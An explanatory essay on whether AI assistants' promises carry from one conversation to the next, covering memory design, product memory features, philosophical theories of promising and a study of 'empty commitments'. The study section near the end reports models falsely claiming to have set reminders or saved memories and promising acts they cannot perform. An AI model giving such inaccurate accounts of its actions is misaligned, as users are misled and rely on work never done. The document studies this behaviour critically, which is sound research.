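# Promises and Commitments That AI Assistants Carry From One Conversation to the Next

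## How an assistant carries anything from one conversation to the next

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer users in ordinary language and increasingly carry out tasks for them. The underlying model can use the text of a conversation, or session, while it lasts. Many assistants now also have cross-session memory, which is text the software stores from earlier conversations and supplies in later ones. With memory switched on, an assistant can tell a user on one day what it will do on another, in words that would sound like a promise coming from a person. Philosophers have worked out in some detail what a promise does to the person who makes it. How much of this applies to an assistant depends first on what the software keeps after a conversation closes and how it supplies that to the model later.

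Suppose a user called Mara is preparing a grant application. On Monday, an assistant helping her points out that the budget lines add up to more than the stated total. She has to leave before fixing it. The assistant writes, "When you come back to the grant application, I'll raise the budget error before anything else." On Thursday, she opens a new conversation and asks for help shortening the project summary.

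### The model and the text in front of it

An assistant is built around a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces a continuation piece by piece. The developer sets the numbers that define this function, called weights, by training the model before release. Conversations do not change the weights. Unless the company has switched to a new version in between, the model that answers Mara on Thursday has the same weights as the one that answered her on Monday.

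Companies do train later models partly on conversations they have collected. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts if the user has left on the setting "Improve the model for everyone". But a new general model is trained on an enormous pool of text, so it could not reliably carry one sentence from a Monday conversation into a Thursday one.

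So anything particular to Mara has to reach the model as text. That text, the context, includes the developer's standing instructions, any documents she attaches, and the conversation so far. Even within a single conversation, the model typically keeps nothing between replies, so the software sends the accumulated exchange again each time. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), a study of the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, links this design to a "token snowball" that other researchers had measured, in which the input grows with every call as the history accumulates. (Tokens are the word fragments that models process.) When the history gets too long, the software has to cut or condense it, and the study counted seven different strategies for doing so. The code of the big consumer assistants is closed to this kind of inspection, but with them too, a promise can drop out of the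 model's view within one long conversation.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on AI agents, treats a working system as a combination of four things: the model, the "harness" of software around it, the environment it acts on, and the user or institution that delegates authority to it. The harness builds the context, manages memory and handles credentials. On this division, "the assistant remembers" is shorthand for the harness putting a piece of old text where the model will process it.

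By default, the harness carries nothing from one conversation to the next. Monday's transcript may still be in Mara's list of past chats, where she can read it, but the model gets none of it on Thursday unless software fetches it. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes Claude without memory as "stateless".

### From a remark to an entry and back

Carrying a statement from one conversation to a later one takes several operations, and each can fail separately. Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) call these operations capture, update, recall and answering in *DyadMem*, a benchmark for long-term memory.

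In the first step, capture, a language model reviews the session and writes each item that seems worth keeping as a memory entry, a single stored record such as "Promised Mara to raise the budget error first". Updating then reconciles new entries with old ones, replacing an old deadline with the new one and removing obsolete entries. When a question arrives in a later session, recall selects the entries that seem relevant, and the software adds them to the context the model uses to answer. A system can also skip writing entries and keep whole transcripts as searchable history, in which case what the assistant carries over depends almost entirely on recall.

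Tao and colleagues built 3,065 multi-session histories, wrote 61,210 questions about them, and tested 20 models. Given the correct memory entries, the models answered between 78.7% and 96.3% of questions correctly. When each model had to build and search its own memory store, accuracy fell to an average of 47.7% for the 16 open-weight models and 57.4% for the four proprietary ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 96.3% to 70.4%. Much of the trouble came from building and maintaining the store. On average, the open-weight models captured only about 15% of the entries that human-checked annotations marked as worth keeping, and the proprietary models about 18%. When models deleted entries as out of date, their choices matched the annotations poorly.

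These figures come from generated conversations, not real users' conversations, and the researchers ran the models under their own prompts, so the results do not measure ChatGPT's or Claude's actual memory feature. Poor capture also had a smaller effect than the capture numbers suggest. Models that missed more than four-fifths of the marked entries still answered around half the questions, probably because many of those entries were never needed. Tao and colleagues also warn that the drop between the two tests does not show how much of the loss each step caused.

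The benchmark sorts entries into six types: the user's profile, facts the user has supplied, the agent's role, its working methods with this user, the decision rules it has learned from feedback, and past events. There is no type for things the agent has undertaken to do. The assistant's promise to Mara on Monday would presumably be stored as a past event, the same type as the fact that she had to leave early.

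### What the current products keep, and who can change it

The three large consumer products each combine written entries with some access to old conversations, in different proportions.

ChatGPT has two memory designs. The older one keeps a list of saved memories, which are details the user asked it to remember or that it saved as useful context. The newer one continually revises a broader summary. A separate setting lets ChatGPT draw on past chats directly, but OpenAI cautions that information derived this way can change as ChatGPT updates what is most useful to remember. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* therefore advises users to put anything they want ChatGPT always to keep in mind into saved memories. A commitment that appears only in chat history is less certain to carry over to later conversations.

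Anthropic changed how Claude's memory works in August 2026. Claude used to condense conversations into a synthesis that it refreshed every 24 hours, and it still does for some Enterprise customers. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes the new design, in which Claude writes short topic files during a conversation, so a deadline the user mentions in passing is available in the next one. Paying users can also have Claude search their past chats. This search uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and adds them to the context, and it appears on screen as a step Claude takes.

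Gemini's memory feature generates what Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) calls "personalized insights" from the user's saved chats. Separately, Gemini keeps instructions the user has given it until the user deletes them. Saved chats expire after 18 months by default.

OpenAI states that ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response, but looks for context when that is likely to improve the answer. Anthropic says Claude's chat search runs when the user asks about an earlier discussion. Both approaches suit questions about the past, but they are awkward for Mara's case. On Thursday she asks about her project summary, and a search guided by that question could easily miss the note about the budget, which the assistant had promised to bring up without being asked. Each Claude project also has its own memory, so if Monday's conversation took place inside a project and Thursday's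 outside it, the note would not be available on Thursday. Temporary chats in ChatGPT and incognito chats in Claude do not save memories.

Users can generally inspect and change the record. Mara can open her Claude topics, read the one about her grant, and rewrite or delete it. That topic is the only record the assistant has of what it told her. With ChatGPT, she can be less sure what there is to edit, because OpenAI says that the memory summary is a high-level view and that the sources listed beneath a response may not include every factor behind it.

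People other than the user also have some control over what is kept. If Mara uses Claude through her employer, the account's owner cannot view or edit her individual memories in the product, but administrators can export them. An owner who turns memory off for the organization deletes every member's entries at once. Parents can manage memory settings on a linked teenager's ChatGPT account. At Google, human reviewers read a subset of chats, and the company keeps the reviewed copies for up to three years even if the user deletes the originals.

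Suppose Mara deletes Monday's conversation. According to Google, deleting a past chat stops Gemini from using it for personalization. In Claude's current design, the memory entry survives the deletion, and in ChatGPT a separately saved memory can too. Mara could then have a note that the assistant promised her something but no transcript to check it against.

### Remembering, running and having permission

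Memory supplies text to a model only after something else, usually a user's message, has started it running. That is enough for some promises. On Monday the assistant promised Mara it would do something "when you come back". She starts Thursday's conversation herself, so the assistant only needs the right text at that moment.

If the assistant had said "I'll email you a reminder on Wednesday morning", it would have needed a scheduler, which is software that starts the assistant at a set time or on a set event without a message from the user. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* describes one for Gemini Spark, Google's feature for running tasks in the background. A schedule there can start a task at a set time, when a matching email arrives, or when there is news about a chosen topic. It does not run if the user has hit a usage limit or already has 15 tasks going,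 run times are approximate, and turning Spark off pauses every schedule. The scheduler is separate from the assistant's memory, so the entry "Promised to email Mara on Wednesday" could be stored accurately even if the email was never sent.

Permission is a separate requirement from memory and scheduling. If Monday's assistant had told Mara it would correct the total in her department's shared spreadsheet overnight, it would have needed both a schedule and lasting access to the file. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* notes that a schedule may run while the user is offline and unable to stop an unintended action, and that some tasks may require the user's confirmation first. If a task due at three in the morning needs confirmation, it may have to wait until Mara wakes up. Access can also end while the memory remains. OpenAI explains that disconnecting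 an app from ChatGPT ends future access, but past conversations that used the app's content remain.

Zhu and Cai list conversation context, episodic memory, a resumable task record, a learned skill and durable authority, and write that these "are not interchangeable". An assistant's promise to act later is an empty commitment if nothing in its tools or running conditions can carry it out, however accurately its memory records the promise.

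### What Thursday's conversation receives

If memory is off on Thursday, the model receives the developer's instructions and Mara's request about the summary, but nothing from Monday. If she attaches the whole application, the assistant may notice that the budget does not add up, and may even mention it first. She would then get what she was told she would get, but only by luck, because Monday's conversation had no effect on the reply.

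With a short entry, the context holds the instructions, Mara's request, and one additional line, "Promised Mara to raise the budget error first". The assistant can open with the budget, but the line doesn't specify which error or how serious it was. The assistant may have to ask Mara, who was relying on it to remember. Capture might instead have produced a line such as "Mara's grant budget contains an error", which omits the promise to raise it.

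If Thursday's conversation includes the full Monday transcript, perhaps because Mara pasted it in, the model has the mismatched total, the exact wording of what the assistant said, and any reply Mara made. The model would have received nearly the same text if she had typed her Thursday request at the end of the Monday conversation, because the software would have sent Monday's exchange followed by her new message. One difference is that a pasted transcript arrives as material from the user, while in a continued conversation the earlier replies are labeled as the assistant's. The weights are identical in both cases, so it is hard to find the point in the machinery where continuing a conversation becomes reading about one.

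With either the entry or the transcript, the assistant can do on Thursday what Monday's assistant said it would do. If it went straight to the summary and ignored the budget, Mara would probably feel let down. Yet Monday's statement reached Thursday's conversation as one line of text among others, which might include her preferences and last month's deadlines. Does that line bind Thursday's assistant, as a person's word on Monday binds the same person on Thursday, or does it only inform the assistant that something was once said?

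## What a promise is, and whether an assistant's words can be one

When one person promises something to another, the promisor undertakes to do it and so has an obligation to the promisee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) explains why this obligation is odd. People owe it to everyone not to harm them, but a promisor owes the promised act only to the promisee. The promisor also takes on the obligation voluntarily, and seems to create it just by speaking. David Hume, in his *Treatise* of 1739–40, found this last feature so mysterious that he compared it to transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine that a priest's words change bread and wine into the body and blood of Christ. The promisee gains a right to the act and, normally, the power to release the promisor from the obligation.

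If what the assistant told Mara on Monday was a promise in this sense, the memory entry "Promised Mara to raise the budget error first" records an obligation. Otherwise, it records only that the assistant produced certain words, and the assistant has at most an instruction to follow in Thursday's conversation.

### Promises and their neighbors

Many remarks about the future are not promises. "The budget will probably come up again when you open the file" is a prediction. If it turns out false, the speaker made a mistake but did not let Mara down. A statement of intention tells her what the speaker plans to do but leaves the speaker free to change the plan. Alida Liberman gives an example in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*. Someone says that they promise to come to your band's show and intend to come, but may drop the plan if a better offer turns up. They have told you their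 intention but have not promised anything. Similarly, someone who announces in front of you that they have resolved to run a marathon has no obligation to you to run it.

An offer ("I can start with the budget next time, if you like") is not binding until the other person accepts it. The philosopher Stephen Darwall compares promises to gifts, in that a promise exists only if the promisee accepts it, or at least does not reject it.

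Accepting an order also creates a commitment, but in a different way. Suppose Mara had typed "Remind me about the budget first next time" and the assistant had replied "Will do". Her request would have determined what the assistant was to do, and the reply would only have confirmed it. Much of what assistants say about their later conduct is acceptance of this kind, because developers train them to follow users' instructions.

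On Monday, though, the assistant volunteered without Mara asking, and its wording ("before anything else") left no room for a better offer. It did not use the word "promise", but Beddor notes in *Moorean Promises* that a plain "I will" can be a promise in the right setting. Mara had to leave and may not have replied, but on Darwall's account her silence could be enough. If a colleague had written the same sentence, most people would call it a promise.

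### Debtor, creditor, condition

Computer scientists needed an account of commitments because, when independent programs exchange messages, designers have to specify what one program then owes another. In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh (1999) defined a commitment as a relation C(x, y, G, p). The debtor, x, is the agent that has the commitment, and the creditor, y, is the agent that receives it. G is the group whose norms apply and which hears disputes between x and y, and p is the condition that has to come about for x to discharge the commitment.

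Singh's p is a state of affairs, so with a conditional promise the trigger has to go inside it. The same idea is easier to read if the trigger and the action have their own places:

x owes y action α once condition φ holds, unless someone entitled to do so releases x.

For Monday's sentence, x is the assistant, y is Mara, φ is Mara's coming back to the grant application, and α is raising the budget error before anything else. The commitment requires nothing until Thursday, when Mara asks for help with the summary and so makes φ true. The assistant then discharges the commitment if it raises the budget error first, and violates it if it goes straight to the summary. It is hard to say with confidence what x and G are. "The assistant" could mean Monday's conversation, the model, the product or the company. No group obviously serves as G, unless it is the company, with its terms of service, or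 Mara's employer, if she uses a work account.

The formula suits software because it requires no knowledge of the debtor's mind. Singh insisted that observers judge whether an agent has met a commitment by what happens in the world, not by the agent's mental states. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) contrasts two ways of reading a "promise" message between programs. On a mentalist reading, the sender commits to having an intention, which outsiders often cannot check because they cannot see the program's inner workings. On a social reading, the sender commits to doing the task, and anyone who saw the message can check whether it did.

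By that standard, Monday's sentence could create a commitment even if nothing in the assistant resembles an intention, but only under rules that count such sentences as creating commitments. Designers can write those rules for their own agents, but nobody has clearly written them for Mara and her assistant. The formula also describes the structure of a commitment without explaining why a debtor ought to honor it, which is a question for moral philosophy.

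### Four accounts of why a promise binds

Theories of promising fall into four main families, which differ on where the obligation comes from and how much they require of the promisor's mind.

Normative power theorists hold that promisors bind themselves directly, by intentionally communicating that they are hereby doing so. David Owens explains this power by what he calls an authority interest. If you promise me a lift home, I gain the right to require you to drive me, and people often want such rights for their own sake, apart from wanting to know what will happen. Seana Shiffrin instead grounds the power in close relationships, which she argues people could not conduct well, on terms of equal respect, without it.

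Both versions need a promisor who can take on an obligation by intending to, so an assistant that cannot mean anything by its words cannot do this. Owens's argument doesn't seem to help much, even though it starts from the promisee's interest and Mara could well want a say over what happens on Thursday. She already has that say, because she can tell the assistant to raise the budget error and it will normally try to comply. A friend who promises her something hands over a decision that was the friend's to make, and it is hard to see what decision of its own the assistant would be handing over. Shiffrin's argument fits the case worse, since few people think that Mara and her assistant need to deal with each other as equals.

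According to convention theories, a promise is a move in a social practice, as a home run is a move in baseball. John Rawls's central rule is that anyone who says "I promise to do X" in the appropriate circumstances must do X, unless certain excusing conditions apply. To explain why breaking the rule is wrong, he added a principle of fairness, which requires people to do their part in a just institution if they have voluntarily accepted its benefits. On this view, people who break promises take advantage of a practice that depends on others keeping theirs.

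T. M. Scanlon objected that this account implies a broken promise wrongs everyone who relies on promises, when it wrongs the promisee. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace (2003) answered with a hybrid view, in which the convention gives the promisee a reason to trust and the betrayal of that trust explains why she in particular has a complaint.

Convention theories seem easier to apply to software, since promising, like making a move in a game, may require only saying the right words at the right point. Rawls did require a promise to be voluntary and deliberate, but a practice could in principle drop that requirement for some participants. Whether the existing practice includes assistants depends on what people actually do, which may change. The fairness principle is harder to extend to assistants because it applies to those who benefit from the practice. The assistant gains nothing when Mara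 believes it, but the company behind it benefits, since an assistant whose "I'll" people believe is a more attractive product. If the assistant then fails to mention the budget on Thursday, any free-riding is probably the company's.

Expectation theories trace the obligation to what the promisor leads the promisee to believe. Scanlon's version, Principle F, requires that A voluntarily and intentionally lead B to expect that A will do X. A must also know that B wants to be assured of this, act in order to give that assurance, and have good reason to think that B now has it. B must know that A has these beliefs and intentions, and A must know that B knows. If these conditions are met, then absent some special justification, A must do X unless B consents to A's not doing it.

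Read strictly, Principle F requires more of the promisor's mind than convention theories do, and an assistant without knowledge or aims fails nearly every clause. But the concern behind it is simpler. People should not lead others to count on something and then let them down. Suppose Mara trusts Monday's sentence, writes no reminder for herself, and submits the application on Thursday with the wrong total. She has suffered a loss by relying on what she read. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who treats promises as invitations to rely, counts the promisee as wronged only if there is some such loss, while for Scanlon it is enough that the promisee reasonably believed the thing would be done and it was not. On either view, a company that releases an assistant that regularly produces such sentences, without a reliable way to carry them out, may wrong Mara even if the software has no mind, because the people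 who run the company can foresee what users will believe.

The wrong here would be misleading someone, and a company could avoid it more easily than a promisor can escape a promise. Liberman imagines someone who tells an elderly neighbor that they have resolved to mow his lawn. If they change their mind, they can discharge the obligation that his expectation created by warning him in time. A promisor cannot get out of a promise just by giving notice. So a notice under the chat window that the assistant may not remember earlier conversations might answer Mara's complaint if it rests on her expectations, but not if she had been promised something.

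Critics of expectation theories raise two objections that bear on assistants. The first is that the theories are circular. Normally I trust you to do something because your promise obliges you to, but on this view the obligation exists only once I trust you. Software can easily avoid the circle, because Mara could base her expectation on the assistant's record, as a traveler relies on a usually punctual train. But then the promise has no particular role, and she would have as much reason to rely on a prediction. The second objection is that someone who has broken so many promises that nobody believes them any longer would not be bound by new ones. A user who knew how poorly models stored entries in the *DyadMem* tests would expect little of an assistant's word, so on this theory the assistant or its company would owe her correspondingly little.

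In Margaret Gilbert's theory of joint commitment, the promisor and promisee together commit themselves to endorse, as a body, a plan on which the promisor does the promised act. Each must openly express to the other a readiness to be committed in this way. Once both know that both have done so, they are bound jointly, not just by private decisions. On this account, if Mara closed the window without replying, there may be no joint commitment. Had she answered "Great, let's do that", she would have taken on a duty too, because each party must do what they can to help the plan succeed. Switching off the assistant's memory on Wednesday would seem to go against that duty. The assistant would have to be ready to commit, express that readiness, and share common knowledge of the commitment with Mara. If Thursday's conversation has no record of Monday's, only Mara still knows that there is a plan.

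### Conditions on Monday's sentence

A person who has the power to promise can still make a defective promise. In *Speech Acts* (1969), John Searle set out conditions for a promise without defect. The promise must be about the speaker's own future act. The hearer must prefer that the speaker do it, and it must not be obvious to both that the speaker would do it anyway. A sincere promisor intends to do the act, and any promisor intends the utterance to create an obligation and the hearer to recognize this. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a paper on promises by AI agents, also cites Searle for the point that a promise is defective when the speaker cannot perform the act.

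Monday's sentence meets most of the conditions that concern the situation. It is about the assistant's own later conduct. Mara would want to know about the error before submitting, and it was not obvious that an assistant just asked to shorten a summary would bring up the budget. Whether it could do so depends on her settings and the software. The remaining conditions concern what the speaker intends, so whether the sentence meets them depends on whether an assistant has intentions.

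Bob Beddor proposes a norm that is easier to apply: people should promise to do something only if they know they will do it. His main evidence is that it sounds wrong to say "I promise to walk your dog, but I don't know whether I will". Equivalent sentences sound just as bad in Vietnamese, Afrikaans, Serbian, Mandarin and Japanese, so the oddity does not come from the English verb. The idea that promises express intentions cannot explain it, because people often intend to do things they are unsure they can do. People also decline to promise for this reason. When the North Vietnamese negotiator Lê Đức Thọ pressed Henry Kissinger in 1973 to commit to faster removal of landmines, Kissinger replied, "I can't promise what I don't know."

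Under this norm, Monday's assistant should not have made the promise. What happens on Thursday depends on Mara's settings and on what the software stores and retrieves, and the assistant had no way to know from the conversation how that would turn out. The promise would have been improper even if Thursday went perfectly, because the assistant did not know that it would. By contrast, an assistant that has saved a note can properly say, "I've saved a note about the budget error, but check it yourself before you submit."

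Beddor holds that a promise made without knowing one will keep it is faulty, as a lie is a faulty assertion, but may still bind the speaker. He also thinks hearers may normally presume that speakers follow the norm, and he argues that his account solves the circularity problem. If Mara may presume that a promisor knows they will keep the promise, she has a reason, independent of the obligation, to expect them to keep it. This makes an assistant's overconfident "I'll" look worse, because it relies on a presumption that people, unlike software, have earned. Beddor names Berislav Marušić and Liberman among those who reject the norm and think someone can properly promise while knowing they may fail.

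Liberman derives the obligation from the mental state that a promise expresses. Michael Bratman, whose work she draws on, distinguishes intentions from desires partly by their stability, and she takes promises to express something more stable than an ordinary intention, namely a resolution. Her argument has three premises:

1. Promising to do something expresses a resolution to do it, conditional on the promisee's acceptance.
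2. A resolution of that kind commits the person who forms it, both rationally and morally, other things being equal.
3. Publicly expressing a mental state obliges a person to act as that state requires, whether or not they are really in it.

It follows that a promise binds the person who makes it even if they are insincere. Liberman claims only that the bare act of promising creates a modest obligation. In her example, someone on a delayed plane promises a stranger that they will write the airline a bad review. Breaking that promise is slightly wrong, even if the stranger will never find out.

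At first this theory seems the most favorable to the assistant, because it depends on what the assistant expressed on Monday and not on whether it had truly resolved anything. Mara could reasonably take "I'll raise the budget error before anything else" to express a resolution. But Liberman adds that promisors have to recognize that they are promising. This is meant to explain why no promise seems to exist when someone tells her personal trainer that she has resolved to lift weights with the trainer five times a week if the trainer agrees, and the trainer agrees. An assistant can classify its own sentence as a promise if someone asks, but whether this amounts to recognizing what it is doing is much the same question as whether it means what it says. Liberman supports the third premise with cases of people who pretend to be in a state that they could have been in, such as a wife who falsely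 tells her spouse that she has forgiven her. The premise does not obviously extend to something that could never resolve on anything.

### Can a language model perform a speech act?

Almost every route to a promise has so far run through the same question. Philosophers call asserting, ordering, thanking and promising speech acts, meaning things people do in saying something. Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that language models cannot perform any of them. The argument runs as follows:

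1. Nothing can learn causal relations from statistical associations alone, and associations are all that standard language models learn from. So they do not understand causation.
2. Theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions, consists in grasping a causal theory, on which, for example, beliefs and desires together cause actions. So language models lack it and have no concept of a belief or an intention.
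3. To perform a speech act, a speaker must aim to affect the hearer's state of mind by getting the hearer to recognize that very aim. A speaker with no concept of mental states cannot have such an aim.
4. So language models cannot perform speech acts.

The first step comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates it with church records kept in Murcia, Spain, from 1600 to 1836. Rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The economists who studied the records think that droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain. A learner cannot tell from the correlation alone whether they are right or the prayers worked, and so needs some causal assumptions to begin with.

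Tiehen accepts Pearl's claim without defending it at length, and this is probably the weakest part of the argument when applied to today's assistants. Developers now also train models by having them take actions, such as running code, and scoring the results, which is closer to intervening in the world than to reading old records. This does not refute Pearl, but it makes "associations alone" a doubtful description of how they learn. The second step assumes that people use a theory to understand minds, but some psychologists think people instead use their own minds to simulate the states of others.

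Tiehen addresses the objection that models do well on tests of theory of mind. In one study, GPT-4 correctly answered 93% of questions about sixth-order mental states (I know that you believe that I want, and so on), against 82% for human adults. He replies that models may get these answers from statistical relations among words such as "believe" and "intend", without grasping the states the words stand for. That is possible, but the test scores themselves favor the other side, so his conclusion depends on the first step of his argument.

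Mitchell Green and Jan Michel's *What Might Machines Mean?* (2022) bears on the third step. As Tiehen reports, they propose that a speech act requires only an objective, not an intention, because some kinds of intention may require consciousness, while researchers already describe AI systems as having objectives. Tiehen is willing to grant this, but he argues that an assistant would still need an objective about Mara's beliefs, which it could not have without a concept of belief. He concedes that his argument may fail if speech acts express the speaker's state of mind without being aimed at the hearer's, or if they rest on conventions or norms.

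Chris Cousens takes a route of that sort in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*. Cousens begins with an emailed promise that a language model may have written, and asks whether its recipient has been promised anything. If a promise needs a human intention behind it, people can no longer confidently make or accept promises by email. Cousens suggests that an utterance gets its force from what it adds to the "conversational score", the running record of what the parties have established so far. This is similar to Singh's formula, and it would let Monday's sentence count as a promise. But each conversation has its own score, and Thursday's starts blank unless the software carries something over.

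In *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023), Fintan Mallory accepts that bots do not speak and tries to explain why talking to them still makes sense. He argues that their output is literally meaningless but has meaning within a game of make-believe. The user treats the text as a prop, as a child treats a doll as a baby, and imagines a character who means it. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, thought his secretary was deluded when she asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Mallory thinks she was no more deluded than a theatergoer who cries at a character's death. People can still learn facts this way, as they do from a pocket calculator, because the device's output reliably tracks the truth. He limits the claim to the chatbots that existed when he wrote.

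Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, object that fictionalism treats a modern chatbot like a calculator. Chatbots switch between stating, asking and pretending, and they defend or withdraw their statements when challenged. Williams and Bayne also reject the idea that a chatbot speaks on someone else's behalf. Green and Michel describe an AI system that issues traffic fines for a police department, which clearly endorses whatever the system outputs, but nobody has clearly endorsed each sentence a general-purpose assistant produces.

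Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots are "proto-asserters". A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day has some of what assertion requires, such as a partial understanding of her words and some responsiveness to correction, but lacks the rest. Chatbots, they argue, also have some of what assertion requires, but in a different combination. They cite experiments in which changing a model's internal representation of truth made it treat false statements as true, which suggests something like belief. The evidence for intention-like states is weaker. Researchers have found internal patterns that switch a model into a task such as translating a text. Those patterns exist while the model processes the text, so even a genuine counterpart of intention on Monday would not itself last until Thursday.

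### From asserting to promising

Nearly all of this debate is about assertion, and its negative conclusions apply to promising more readily than its positive ones. Tiehen's argument applies to promises if, as many theorists hold, every kind of speech act depends on aims directed at the hearer's mind. Beddor thinks his norm supports the view that promises are a kind of assertion. If they are, anything that can't assert can't promise either.

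The case for proto-assertion does not extend so easily to promises, and Williams and Bayne acknowledge that a chatbot that can assert might not be capable of every other speech act. They argue partly that chatbots' factual statements have the function of informing people, since developers tune models for accuracy and people use them for that reason. To argue the same for "I'll raise it on Thursday", one would have to show that developers also tune models and build software so that what an assistant says it will do later gets done. Their evidence from behavior is also harder to apply to promises. An assistant can defend or retract a challenged claim in the same conversation, as an asserter must, but a promisor has to act when the time comes, which for Mara's assistant means in another conversation.

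It is also unclear what a partial promise would be. Green and Michel deny that speech acts come in degrees, and write that promising, asserting, appointing and betting are "qualitative rather than quantitative notions". Williams and Bayne's graded view seems better for assertion, because a listener can give a toddler's report as much weight as it deserves. Promising is harder to grade. Liberman shows that a promise can bind weakly, but a weak obligation is still an obligation, and Mara either has a claim to hear about the budget first or does not. Adults who hear a three-year-old say "I'll tidy up tomorrow" can enjoy the remark without planning around it, but Mara may have relied on the assistant's words and not written herself a reminder.

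Fictionalism also treats assertions and promises differently. A make-believe assertion can teach someone a real fact if the device behind it is accurate, but a make-believe promise creates no real obligation, just as an actor doesn't owe another actor what his character swore on stage. On Mallory's view, then, the assistant's words on Monday can still be good evidence of what will happen on Thursday, depending on how reliably the software makes such statements come true.

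## Whether the assistant has the means to keep its word

Mara can rely on the promise the assistant made on Monday only if three things hold. The software must make the promised act possible, the assistant must do whatever the act depends on during the Monday conversation, and it must act at the right moment on Thursday. If any of these fails, Mara sees only that the assistant didn't mention the budget, but the causes and remedies differ.

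### Promises with nothing behind them

An engineer who knows how an assistant is configured can often tell, as soon as it makes a promise, that it has no way to keep it. In *Empty Commitments*, Jiaqi Tang and colleagues built an automatic checker on this idea. They start from Singh's formula and add a time window for the promised act. A promise is then empty if no sequence of steps open to the assistant could carry out the act within that window. They sort empty commitments by what is missing:

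- In a capability failure, no tool performs the act. An assistant without access to email writes, "I'll email you the summary."
- In a temporal failure, the act falls due when the assistant is not running and nothing can start it.
- In an agentive failure, someone else has to act and the assistant has no way to pass the request on. A typical example is "A colleague will call you back."

If an assistant without a scheduler says "I'll remind you on Friday at nine," that is a temporal failure, however good its memory is. The assistant's promise to Mara needs only memory, so it is a capability failure when memory is off. If she continued Monday's conversation, the promise would not need memory either. For a similar reason, the researchers exclude promises that wait only for the user's next message from their main counts, since the assistant will run again when the user writes.

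Even when the assistant can do what it promised, it may need to prepare. The researchers call a promise anchored if, before finishing its reply, the assistant calls a tool that enables the promised act. Anchoring the Friday reminder means calling the scheduler, and anchoring Mara's promise means writing a memory entry. If the assistant has the tool but promises without calling it, the promise is unanchored. The checker tests only for the right kind of call, so it would pass a reminder set for the wrong Friday or a memory entry unrelated to the promise, such as one about Mara's taste in fonts.

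This test suits assistants that write their own memory entries during the conversation, as Claude now does. If a separate process condenses conversations afterward, a promise might survive even if the assistant made no call to save it. But the assistant could not know that when it made the promise, so by Beddor's norm it still should not have promised.

Some replies report the act as done instead of promising it, as in "Done! Reminder set for 9 am." If no tool call set the reminder, the researchers count this as a false action claim. Because it is a false statement about the past, explaining what is wrong with it doesn't require a theory of promising. The user still leaves believing, as they would after a promise, that something will happen on Friday.

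### What 293 requests showed

To measure how often this happens, the researchers assembled 293 requests for things an assistant would have to do after replying. There were 93 for reminders and follow-ups, and 50 each for monitoring something, arranging a callback, delivering something later, and remembering something for the next conversation ("Remember that I'm allergic to shellfish for next time"). They took 114 requests from commands to voice assistants and 26 from customer-support data, and wrote the other 153 from templates. They had also hoped to use two large public logs of chatbot conversations, but no request from either passed their review, because people had mostly asked those chatbots for text rather than later action.

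The study gave models each request in five setups. One had no tools, and one had basic tools such as a clock and a calculator. The other three each added one feature to the basic tools: a scheduler, a memory store, or a way to file tickets with a human team. In half the runs, the instructions included a short paragraph stating what the assistant could do after its reply, and in the other half they omitted this information. The model played either a generic assistant or a support agent for a utility company. Four small open-weight models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters each, produced 23,440 replies, and OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol produced another 5,860.

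A reply failed if it contained an empty commitment, an unanchored promise or a false action claim. An honest "I can't do that, but here is how to set an alarm on your phone" counted as a good outcome. The researchers separately tracked needless refusals, where a model declined something the setup allowed, so that a model could not score well by refusing everything.

With no tools and no information about its own limits, the generic assistant failed in 45.9% of replies from the small models: 37.2% contained empty commitments and 8.7% contained false claims of action. Failure rates for the four models ranged from 35.5% to 59.7%. The overall rate fell to 32.8% with basic tools, 28.8% with memory, 23.7% with ticketing and 14.8% with a scheduler.

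The promise to Mara depends on memory, but memory helped least of the three additions, partly because the models kept promising to do things at set times, which memory does not make possible. Temporal failures made up 59.5% of the promises in that setup. The models also misused memory. In 10.4% of replies, the assistant said it had saved something when it had not. Llama 3.1 wrote to memory in 62.8% of its replies and made such false claims in 2.0%. The other three models wrote to memory in fewer than 20% of replies and made false claims in 10.9% to 15.7%, so they seem to have claimed to save things instead of saving them. An assistant that has saved nothing can still tell Mara "I've saved a note about the budget error", and she would have to open her memory settings to find out that it hadn't.

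The small models failed less often as a support agent (in 30.6% of replies with no tools) than as a generic assistant, but they made more promises on other people's behalf. Agentive failures made up 27.3% of the support agent's promises, compared with 1.3% of the generic assistant's.

With no tools, GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of replies, and it made no false action claims in any setup. It achieved this mostly by promising less. Without tools, it honestly declined or told the user how to get the result themselves in 81.6% of replies. When it had a scheduler, it used the tool in 34.8% of replies, and it often asked a question first, such as what time the user wanted. An assistant that behaved this way with Mara would probably have told her on Monday to write herself a note.

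These figures have several weaknesses. GPT-6.1 Sol served as the judge and picked out the promises in every reply, including its own, so no independent judge checked the 4.4%. It also ran with different settings from the small models. For the small models, the researchers compared the checker's labels with 400 labels from two human annotators, who agreed closely with each other. The checker caught 92% of the failures the annotators marked, but about three in ten of the replies it flagged were not failures according to the annotators. The researchers corrected the 45.9% for these false alarms, but not for missed failures, and got a lower bound of 31.5%.

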